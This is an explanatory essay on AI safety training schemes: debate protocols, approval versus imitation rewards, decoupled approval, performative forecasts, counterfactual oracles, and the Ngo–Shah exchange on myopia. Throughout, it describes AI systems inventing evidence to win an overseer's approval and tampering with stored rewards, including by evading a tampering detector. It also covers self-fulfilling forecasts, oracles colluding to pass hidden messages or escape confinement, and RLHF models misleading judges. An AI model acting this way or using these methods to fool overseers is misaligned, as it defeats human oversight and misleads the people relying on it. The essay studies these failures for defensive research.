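Debate has its own problem even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Bob learns from a quick test that her claim is false. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but Bob would have to factor the number to find out which, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. So he has to guess which range to dispute, and he will usually guess wrong. Beth Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had come up in debates between people.

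*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the roles so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim she thinks Bob misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches one that the judge can check directly.

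In the example with the large number, Bob can give each of the q ranges a probability of 1/q of containing the hidden factor. Alice can't tell which range contains it either, so she will probably pick one where he is off by only 1/q and earn very little.

Alice gets a small opening payment if Bob's initial estimate agrees with her answer. In each round, she earns money if Bob's new estimates are inconsistent with his previous one in the direction she named, and loses money if the inconsistency is in the other direction. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's new estimates. Later payments are larger. Alice's final reward is the sum of all the payments, and Bob's is the negative of that sum.

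The paper's example of a suitable question is whether most studies of a drug support it, when two thirds of them really do. Suppose the judge can check one study directly, so there is a single round before the final check. The protocol's formulas then give an opening payment of 1/16, a maximum of 1/4 in the round and a maximum of 1 at the end. Alice truthfully answers yes. Her payments depend on what Bob does:

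| Bob's estimates | Opening | Round | Final check | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Says no, then honest about the studies | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says no, then doubts the studies to match | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, Bob has to make a "no" look consistent, so he claims that a quarter of the supporting studies are wrong without saying which, which implies that each has a 75% chance of being right. Alice picks one and says Bob's estimate is too low. The judge finds the study sound, and Alice earns 1 − 0.75. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, so he does best by being honest from the start.

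But he does best only if he counts the whole sum. With per-step myopia, Bob would say no at the start to save 0.0625, then doubt the studies to save 0.25 in that round. The loss would come at the final check, when he has no choices left. Alice also needs to look ahead, because her reward for choosing the right study comes only at that check. So the rewards in prover-estimator debate are not local, even though the developer calculates them round by round. The protocol needs debaters that care about the whole debate, whereas market making needs a persuader that doesn't.

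Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. One assumes that an honest Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up, and that her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. The drug example has ρ = 4. Under these assumptions, if the debate has d rounds before the final check, Alice can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however much computing power Bob has.

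The other result limits what a dishonest Alice can earn, and doesn't need stability. For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob of limited size can hold her average reward to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. Bob's computation may consult Alice's own strategy.

Together these results describe what happens if Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best response, an arrangement called a Stackelberg equilibrium. Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly if each assumption about her argument fails on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of them. For her to answer more than 95% correctly with ρ = 4 and five rounds, each assumption can fail on no more than about one question in 410,000.

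The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will find him. It constructs him using the true answers, which nobody could compute in practice. His size also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so Alice could still win with a wrong answer to a particular one.

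The mathematics also treats human judgement as an oracle that returns a fixed answer to each question and can't be flattered or confused. The protocol helps by asking the judge about only one small claim, but the proof doesn't show that people judge small claims correctly. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) plainer account, a reader asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable. Irving replied that such a systematic bias could make the full, unabridged computation unsafe even without the debate. He also said that Bob has to know what Alice knows, and that a much stronger Alice could find arguments Bob can't defend against.

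Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. She had always seen the problem as telling honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones, and the new protocol can reject both. For example, suppose a correct proof has 100 steps, all of which have to hold. Bob can claim that one step is wrong and give each step a 1% chance of being the wrong one. Even an honest Alice can then show only that his probability for a step is off by 0.01. The protocol protects the user from a false proof of this kind, but it can't reliably reward a true one.

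### A simpler version with a plain verdict

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, 2026) replaces the staged payments with a simple win or loss. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims, but now she states whether each is true. Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with it. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her about the last subclaim.

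Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her claim, when at most half do. She must then have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts as supporting her. If Bob picks one of the papers she counts at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching a false statement, even if he has no idea which papers she misdescribed. If she had instead claimed that 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single error could overturn her conclusion, so Bob would win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive.

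This protocol covers the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate but has stronger guarantees. An honest Alice who can find a stable argument and answer its subclaims always wins. If Alice gives a wrong answer, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d on every individual question, whatever her strategy. Bob can use the same strategy against any Alice, whereas in prover-estimator debate his winning strategy depends on hers. Li and colleagues therefore describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is best whatever the other side does.

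With ρ = 4 and five levels of subclaims, the chance of catching Alice in any one run may still be only 1 in 1,024, and Bob would need about 3,070 runs to catch her with 95% probability. This is far better than checking every branch, which would take 9.5 billion judgements with 99 subclaims at each level. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. When every step is this sensitive and all the final questions are different, being right 95% of the time takes at least 922 judgements.

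The reward here is even less local than in prover-estimator debate, because a single verdict covers every move. The small chance of detection also brings back the problem with the scanner reports. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, lying in a single run may reduce Alice's expected reward by only about 0.001, and a slight interest in the outcome would outweigh that. The developer could make her forfeit all her reward if Bob catches her in any of several thousand runs. For that to deter her, she would have to care about all of those runs together, so her myopia would have to apply to an episode that includes them all.

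Debaters can still collude across debates even if each has a dominant strategy within every debate. Defecting is the dominant strategy in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but patient players can agree to cooperate when the game is repeated. So even with this stronger guarantee, the developer needs debaters that don't care about later debates.

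## Manipulation that pays off within a single answer

Local rewards leave single-step manipulation in place, because misleading the overseer may be the easiest way to win the reward for a single answer.

Suppose the hospital is again choosing between scanners A and B, and the parent will recommend A if it has fewer than 6 failures a year. The parent asks one component for A's failure rate. This time the only records cover three months and show two failures. The component could answer that this suggests about eight a year, but that three months is too short to be sure. The overseer finds this vague and scores it 0.6. The component could instead claim that a service log from another hospital shows an average of 4.0 failures a year over five years. No such log exists, but the overseer can't quickly check this and scores the answer 0.9.

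The component earns its 0.9 as soon as the overseer finishes reading. It needs no plan for the parent, the hospital or its own later answers, so even a perfectly myopic component would invent the log. The argument for local rewards depends on better answers scoring higher, which does not happen here.

The parent then recommends A because 4.0 is below 6. If the scanner actually fails about eight times a year, the root answer is wrong, even though the component's reward didn't depend on which scanner the hospital bought. If the overseer had distrusted low figures, the component would have invented a log showing twelve failures, and the hospital would have bought B. The root answer therefore depends on what the overseer finds convincing.

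When the same overseer scores many components, their errors can be biased in the same direction. Suppose twenty components each report the failures of one part, the true total is 8, and the overseer scores reassuring reports slightly higher. If each component underreports by 0.2, the reported total falls to 4. Each component earns its extra reward separately, so it doesn't need to expect the others to do the same, as components that share a goal would.

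Better checking would help. If an invented log scores 0 when exposed, inventing one still raises the average score unless the overseer exposes more than a third of them. In debate, an opponent has a reason to expose them, but in an amplification tree the overseer has to do it alone or with help from other model calls, which the developer may have trained in the same way.

### Scoring against an answer written beforehand

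If the developer uses an imitation reward instead, the overseer looks at the three months of records without seeing the component's answer and writes "about eight". A program then compares the component's report with the overseer's figure, here using the formula 1 − |report − 8| / 10.

| Component's answer | Approval reward | Imitation reward |
|---|---|---|
| About eight, from a short record | 0.6 | 1.0 |
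| 4.0, from an invented log | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The component now loses 0.4 for inventing the log. A more convincing log wouldn't help, because the overseer has already answered and persuasion can't change how the program calculates the score. A causal influence diagram would no longer have a path from the answer through the overseer's impression to the score.

A person could also do the comparing. Hubinger notes that an approval reward can have the same limit as imitation if the person scores each answer by its distance from what they would have done before seeing it. But the person still reads the component's answer, which can change what they think they would have said. Someone who has just read about a five-year service log may decide they would have said "about four" all along. A program that compares the answer with a written record avoids this problem.

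The drawback of imitation is that a component gains nothing by being better than the overseer. If the overseer misreads the records and writes "about two", the component gets the highest reward by making the same mistake. If the component finds a genuine log that the overseer missed, showing 7.1 failures a year, reporting that figure lowers its reward to 0.91. An overseer who consults many copies of the model may instead write answers that are too good for the model to copy. The model's attempt to imitate such an answer can be worse than a simpler answer of its own.

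Hubinger sees a case for approval because people can often recognise a good idea that they couldn't have produced. Approval might therefore give a richer training signal and let models contribute arguments no human would have thought of. But it also lets them contribute arguments that sound good and are useless. The developer will notice if these fail as soon as someone tries them, but if they take years to fail, approval training will look more successful than it is.

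Imitation also reproduces the overseer's method. Suppose an overseer asks the model for a hundred draft answers and adopts the most convincing one. The overseer is then searching by hand for the answer that wins approval, and a component that imitates the overseer well will learn to produce the most convincing draft. Telling overseers not to work this way is easy, but some problems may be hard to solve without such a search.

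### Where the two kinds of amplification lead

Imitation leads to HCH, whereas approval training leads to a tree that alternates between models and people, with the newest model, M, at the top. M gives the answer a person would approve of most after consulting an older model, M′. M′ does the same for a person consulting a still older model, M″, and so on down the tree. Each model therefore maximises the approval of a different subtree, made up of a person and the older models and people below them.

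Hubinger considers this tree harder to reason about than HCH, because one would have to work out what arbitrary models do when they maximise the approval of a person whose advisers are also maximising approval. He thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee that the tree is safe, especially since the models may game the approval signal.

In the scanner example, a careful overseer might ask M′ whether the other hospital's service log exists. But M′ learned to give answers that earlier overseers approved of, and those overseers may have preferred a confident "yes" to "I can't tell". If so, the check is unreliable for the same reason as the original answer.

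Inspecting the model's internals may not solve this. Hubinger warns that if the approval score includes such an inspection, M may learn to hide facts from the overseer or to make its internals harder to read. He also allows that approval training might instead make M a more helpful adviser, and better advice would make the overseer harder to fool.

### Scoring an action other than the one taken

Some manipulation changes the score without persuading anyone. For example, a component that can run code might edit the file where the developer stores its rewards. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method aimed at this kind of tampering.

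At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and submits the other to the overseer as a query. The overseer scores the query, and the developer trains the agent on that score. Uesato and colleagues compare this with a slower arrangement, in which the agent describes each action and waits for a score before acting. In that arrangement, an action can't affect its own score because it hasn't happened yet. Drawing the two actions separately has a similar effect without making the agent wait.

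Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a score of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the developer records next. The recorded scores are:

| Action taken | Query: work | Query: press the button |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Press the button | 11 | 10 |

In ordinary approval training, the overseer always scores the action the agent has just taken. Working scores 1 and pressing the button scores 10, so the agent learns to press. With decoupled approval, the agent's action doesn't affect which query the overseer sees. Whichever action the agent takes, the query about working scores 1 more than the query about pressing, so the agent learns to work. Uesato and colleagues prove that if tampering adds the same amount to the score of every possible query, the average training update is the same as it would be with accurate scores.

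They tested the method in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The room stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. They trained agents with two standard algorithms, Q-learning and policy gradients, and counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
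|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so it presumably knocked them by accident. The best decoupled agent tampered no more often than this agent did.

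Myopia alone kept the approval agents without decoupling from creating opportunities to tamper, but they still used the ones they came across. They optimised each action for its own score, so they had no reason to go looking for the blocks and tampered far less than the ordinary agent. But when the route to the apples passed a block, they picked it up and threw it.

Uesato and colleagues also tried to penalise tampering directly, using a neural network trained to detect it. The agent eventually learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed, and the agent tampered in 84% of episodes. An overseer who marks down every fabrication they recognise may likewise end up with a component that produces ones they don't.

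The agents were small, and most results came from two training runs each. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, so no human judged the agents' actions. Uesato and colleagues point out that people may find decoupled approval harder to give, because they have to imagine the results of an action the agent didn't take.

For question answering, the main difficulty with decoupling is its assumption that tampering raises every score equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the score only of queries about themselves. Persuasive text works this way. If the component submits the invented log as its query, the overseer has to read it to score it, and scores it 0.9 as before. Decoupling would protect the file of rewards, but it would not stop an answer from manipulating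 the overseer who reads it.

*Open Problems with Myopia* argues that perfect decoupling is impossible, because an overseer can't judge an action without learning something about it, which affects their state of mind. Its example, adapted from Richard Ngo, is an agent that plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. A supervisor who reads the propaganda may be persuaded by it to approve, but one who doesn't can't tell how the novel will affect its readers. Supervisors could reject everything they haven't fully examined, but the agent could then do only things whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain. A neutral summary of the novel might help if whoever writes it isn't also trying to win approval.

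### Answers that make themselves true

Checking answers against reality removes the need for an overseer's opinion. But when the answer is a prediction, a component can also score well by changing what happens. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. If the AI publishes the probability p, the chance of a run becomes

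p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts is exactly right once published. Oesterheld and colleagues call them fixed points and use them as their standard of honesty.

Developers can reward forecasts with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster earns most on average by reporting its real beliefs. This holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, which McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. One common rule, the quadratic score, is twice the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities it gave. Applied to the bank, it gives these averages:

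| Forecast of a run | Chance of a run once published | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain, because announcing a run makes it nearly certain, and a near-certain event is easier to predict than an uncertain one. The forecast of 60% is honest but scores worst of the six. Myopia doesn't prevent this manipulation, because the AI is maximising its reward for a single forecast.

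The problem extends beyond the bank example. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where only one forecast would be honest but another scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

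Better scoring rules can help with yes-or-no questions. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the forecast's influence is limited, a rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to an honest one. They prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes a simple class of rules for yes-or-no questions that removes the incentive to manipulate, in a model where someone can audit the forecaster.

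A perfectly honest forecaster would still have a choice. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are both accurate and earn the same reward under the quadratic score, but the bank probably survives after one and probably fails after the other. A component that must be accurate but is otherwise indifferent could publish either.

In a tree, the developer can avoid the problem by scoring each forecast against the overseer's own forecast instead of against events. The component then can't raise its reward by causing a run, but it also can't learn to forecast better than the overseer.

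### Scoring only what nobody has read

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to keep reality as the judge. An oracle is an AI system that does nothing except answer questions. After their oracle answers, a random draw occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the hidden answer. In all other cases the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. Its reward is

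I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle can earn something only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a counterfactual oracle.

A small neural network trained in this way predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When a prediction becomes public, a company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 if the oracle publishes a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. An oracle rewarded for making published predictions that come true would have predicted 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The counterfactual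 oracle is less accurate about the real outcome, but it has no incentive to influence it.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks about future risks hopes people will act on the predictions and make them false. A counterfactual oracle can give this user what they want by predicting the accident that would happen without the warning, and it loses no reward if the warning prevents the accident. The same paper describes a variant in which answers go unread only in the model that the oracle uses for planning, so nobody has to hide the real answers.

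*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restates the design in ordinary machine learning terms. The developer keeps training the model on a random sample of its questions, chosen after it has answered, and obtains the correct answers without any influence from the model. If the correct answer is what a person would say, the model is rewarded for imitating that person. Because the sample is random, the model also can't tell which answers will count towards training, so it can't behave well only on those.

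Hiding an answer doesn't help if the event being predicted depends on people reading the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is an oracle asked whether a medical treatment will work. The automatic system can score a hidden answer only if someone tests the treatment anyway, so the developer has to pay for trials that the oracle may have recommended against.

Trees have an additional problem because they contain many copies of one model. Suppose two components forecast the same bank run and the developer hides only one forecast. The public reads the other and reacts to it, so the hidden forecast scores well if it predicts that reaction. The next time, their roles may be reversed. Each can learn from the other to make self-fulfilling forecasts, even though neither ever earns a reward for a forecast that people have read. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against hiding one oracle's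 answer and then putting the same question to a second oracle. A commenter on the machine-learning restatement described the same problem among separate groups that each build an oracle for the stock market. The developer of a tree could hide all the forecasts of an event together, but separate groups would have to agree to do so.

### How much a single answer can do

Abram Demski's objection that a system could do great harm within a one-second horizon also applies to a single answer. In the comments on evhub's post, Demski compared changing a system's values to keep it out of trouble with trying to lock it in a box, because both require the developer to foresee how something smarter will get around an obstacle. Demski would generally prefer a system that really does what people want. TurnTrout replied that nobody yet understands why catastrophes happen by default well enough to rule out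 a simple way to remove the incentive. Demski agreed that a very good understanding could provide a solution.

One reply to Demski is to restrict what a component can answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a list of answers that people have checked in advance, which in the extreme case contains only "yes" and "no". Even if the oracle is trying to get out of confinement, it can't do so by answering if nothing on the list would persuade anyone to release it. For more general questions, the developer could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

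The design needs each oracle to care only about its current answer (per-step myopia). An oracle that cared about a whole series of answers could send a dangerous message one harmless piece at a time, and so could several oracles working together. Suppose people consider any message of up to 5 bits safe, which allows 32 possible answers. Two oracles can then send 1,024 combinations. A tree with a thousand such oracles can send 5,000 bits, enough for about a hundred words of ordinary text.

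Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding each oracle's answer before asking the next one. An oracle that already has its reward gains nothing from what a later oracle adds. A local reward has the same effect, as long as the overseer can judge each component's answer without waiting for the rest. Limiting the length of answers complements this by restricting what one component can do, while the local reward removes its incentive to combine with others.

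Neither stops the component with the scanner question from reporting 4. If the developer allows only whole numbers from 0 to 20, the component can't cite an invented log, but it can still answer 4. An overseer who likes low figures will still reward that answer, and now has no explanation to check. Limiting answers to a short list also does little to prevent self-fulfilling ones. If depositors trust the oracle, "yes" is enough to start a bank run. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking questions where naming an outcome can turn it from unlikely to likely.

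The limit also covers only what the component writes. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that their oracle can affect the world only through its answers. A component that can run programs while it works could break into another computer, take extra processing power and then give the same answer as a well-behaved component. A score based only on the answer would be the same for both. This part of Demski's objection has to be addressed with ordinary computer security or direct monitoring of what the component does, which a local reward does not provide.

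### Do models learn to mislead the people who score them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training chatbots to give answers people approve of. People judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the developer trains the first model to earn high predicted scores. This gives the first model an incentive to produce answers that look right, whether or not they are.

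Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether models act on this incentive when nobody intends them to in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote short programs. Both models had first learned to imitate example answers, so comparing them before and after RLHF loosely compares imitation with training for approval.

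For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two rewards, one based on people's judgements of answers to this kind of question and the other on general ratings by chatbot users. For the programs, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This stood in for human checking, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

They then hired 35 people to judge answers to the questions, with 3 minutes for each, and 10 students to judge programs, with 10 minutes for each. The judges didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments, but the judges became easier to convince:

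| Experiment | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

After RLHF, the question-answering model defended wrong choices with selected or invented evidence, much like the component with the service log. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the judges' own tests despite containing errors. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It did no better than chance here, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

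In October 2025, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* cited the result as evidence that deception can survive training with human feedback. That December, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported major bugs in the original code. They think the bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, and may account for a significant part of the findings. When they corrected the problems in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims.

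Chandna and colleagues say that their evidence is not comprehensive. They doubt that the original experiments show much about how far ordinary RLHF leads models to mislead people, at least when the feedback comes from annotators, who differ in important ways from users rating their own conversations. An overseer who scores subquestions is closer to an annotator. Rewarding approval gives models an incentive to mislead that overseer, whatever these experiments show, but how strongly models respond to it is much less certain than it seemed from the 2024 figures.

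## The objection that a far-sighted supervisor brings manipulation back

A local reward doesn't depend on what happens after an answer, but the overseer who sets it may have to think mostly about those later events. If a component's job is to recommend a scanner, a good recommendation works out well over the ten years the hospital keeps the machine. The overseer can't wait ten years to score it, so they base the score on a forecast of how the purchase will go. Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that such forecasts bring long-range consequences back into the reward, and with them the incentive to manipulate.

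Ngo thought training on approval would greatly slow development and add little safety. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer only has to recognise a good outcome, and training identifies the earlier actions that led to it. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could learn from a simple rule for deciding who had won. To train it on approval, someone would have had to understand the merits of each move before AlphaGo learned to play it, which Ngo thought would have set the program back by years or decades. The safety benefit would be small because an overseer who understood the moves that well would still be judging each one by its results.

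### Turning approval into reward

Ngo's formal argument is that for any way of handing out approval, there is a reward that would lead a far-sighted agent to take the same actions. It uses these symbols:

- s is the present situation, or state, and a is the action the agent takes in it.
- s′ is the state that follows, and a′ is any action available there.
- M(s,a) is the approval the overseer gives to action a in state s.
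- R(s,a,s′) is the reward for the single step from s to s′.
- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.
- Q(s,a) is the total reward an agent can expect, after discounting by γ, if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible from then on. This is called the optimal Q-function of R.

The best total is the reward for this step plus the discounted best total from the next state, averaged over the states that might follow:

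Q(s,a) = average of [ R(s,a,s′) + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ].

Ngo puts M in the place of Q and solves for the reward:

R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ max over a′ of M(s′,a′).

With this reward, the expression in square brackets equals M(s,a) whichever state follows, so M satisfies the equation for Q. If γ is below 1 and approval is bounded, the equation has only one bounded solution, so M is the optimal Q-function of R. An agent that maximises its total future reward then ranks its actions exactly as a myopic agent that maximises approval does.

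Suppose γ is 0.9, and the overseer gives 0.8 to an action that leads to a state where the best available approval is 0.5. The reward is 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35. A second action earns less approval now but leads to a state with better options:

| Approval now | Best approval next | Reward for this step | Reward plus discounted future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.7 |

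The far-sighted agent can see the 0.9 ahead, but the reward has already charged for it, so this agent also prefers the first action.

A developer who knows which outcomes are good can write a reward for them, and the most useful approval function is then that reward's optimal Q-function. A component does well on it by working out which actions lead to good outcomes many steps later, which is the planning that myopic training was supposed to make unnecessary. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove that a myopic agent with this ideal approval learns an optimal policy, and they present this as a sign that myopic training can be competitive. But if the original reward has a flaw that lets manipulation score well, an overseer who forecasts that reward perfectly will score manipulation highly too.

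Alex Turner (TurnTrout) thought the equivalence also covered agents with no tendency to seek power. If the overseer approves actions at random, the formula still produces a matching reward, so the agent counts as a far-sighted maximiser even though it behaves randomly. Turner concluded that an argument about approval has to use facts about how the overseer decides what to approve. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, asked why anyone would make the conversion, since the agent already learns from approval how good each action is and would have to work that out again from the converted reward.

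Both replies are sound. The equivalence shows that a short horizon alone guarantees nothing, but it does not show whether the approval people would really give is dangerous.

Ngo limited his argument to agents that cannot influence the training setup. Suppose one action adds 10 to whatever score the developer records at the next step. A far-sighted agent values that at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and takes the action. A myopic agent gives it no value, so the two kinds of training lead to different behavior here. Ngo doubted that this mattered much in practice. He argued that, with basic precautions, an agent is unlikely to stumble on a way to edit its own training code. An agent that does edit it probably intended to, and that intention is the developer's real problem. He called this part of his argument very speculative. His main example concerns people, who are easier to influence by accident than code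 is.

### A novel written one paragraph at a time

In Ngo's original version of the propaganda novel, the developer wants a bestseller but lets the model write only one paragraph at a time and rewards each paragraph separately. No single paragraph is long enough to manipulate anyone. The model plans the whole book, including the propaganda, and submits the opening paragraph.

To judge whether the opening is good, the overseer has to predict the paragraphs that would follow. If the prediction is detailed enough, it includes the propaganda, and reading it influences the overseer. They then give the opening a slightly higher score because of text the model hasn't written yet, and this reinforces the model's habit of planning books that manipulate the overseer.

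If the overseer predicts only that propaganda is coming, without imagining it in detail, they can't tell whether the propaganda would help the book sell. Ngo assumes that the overseer doesn't know in advance what will manipulate them, since otherwise they could penalise it under any kind of training.

A forecast too coarse to reproduce the propaganda may also be too coarse to train a model to do competent work. Ngo compared the novel with building a rocket, where an overseer can reward the model for making a particular bolt only if they can see months ahead why it will be needed. He thought it unlikely that a forecast would be detailed enough for bolts but too coarse for persuasion, because engineering usually depends on exact details more than persuasion does.

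### How much an overseer has to foresee

Shah answered that amplification and debate are designed to keep the overseer ahead of the model by having other copies of the model help the overseer. A model trained this way could surpass any unaided person while still knowing less than its overseer. Shah also doubted that people judge actions mainly by forecasting outcomes. Most people reject killing one person to save five others with that person's organs, and they don't usually reach that judgment by comparing outcomes.

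By the end of the exchange, Ngo and Shah broadly agreed that their disagreement was about whether people can give useful approval without estimating consequences. Shah accepted that an overseer training a more intelligent agent would probably have to focus on consequences. Ngo replied that the answer depends on what happens during amplification, which he wanted to think about further.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a modest result in favour of approval. If the approval for an action accurately estimates how well the overseer could finish the task after it, an agent that maximises the immediate reward plus this approval does at least as well as the overseer would, as measured by the task's reward. The overseer only has to foresee their own next moves, not the agent's.

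AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of its second game against Lee, shows how uncertain the limit is. Farquhar and colleagues think approval could hardly have taught it, because the foresight behind it surprised people. But Filan, interviewing Farquhar's co-author David Lindner, pointed out that Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Some of the openings Go programs discovered look bad at first but make sense if you look ten moves ahead, in a game of about 200. Filan proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement to see how far it surpasses the amateur.

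A simple grid world provides a little evidence on coarse forecasts. The agent should push one box into a hole, but it can earn more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent accurate forecasts based on good behaviour, then added random errors. Even with large errors, they could find a planning horizon at which the agent did the task well without cheating, though it had to look further ahead than a fully myopic agent. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used learned approval instead and saw no cheating, but after far less training the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with exact approval. Neither result settles Ngo's dilemma. Propaganda pushes every forecast in the same direction, unlike the random errors that Farquhar and colleagues tested.

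### Small errors and separate approvals

Shah defended approval mainly by arguing that its errors are less dangerous. Simple rewards for outcomes often encourage gaining power or resources, because these help with almost any goal. A small mistake in such a reward can therefore end up rewarding a catastrophe, which a small mistake in approval usually can't do, because somebody would have to approve of the steps towards it. Shah's example was a program in a boat-racing game that went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race, which a person scoring each action wouldn't have approved of.

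Shah largely accepted that a person handing out rewards would have stopped the boat too. Ngo asked about an overseer who approves of actions insofar as they will lead to more berries, and who would therefore approve of gaining power if that led to more berries. Shah expected the overseer to object on seeing the agent try to take over the world to get berries. Ngo thought that an overseer who noticed this could just as well give a negative reward. Shah agreed in principle, but thought people were better at giving approval than at giving rewards.

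Turner offered a different reason for optimism. A dangerous plan takes many steps, and under myopic training the overseer has to approve each one. Suppose a plan needs ten steps and the overseer wrongly approves a harmful step one time in ten. If the mistakes are independent, the overseer approves all ten steps with a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

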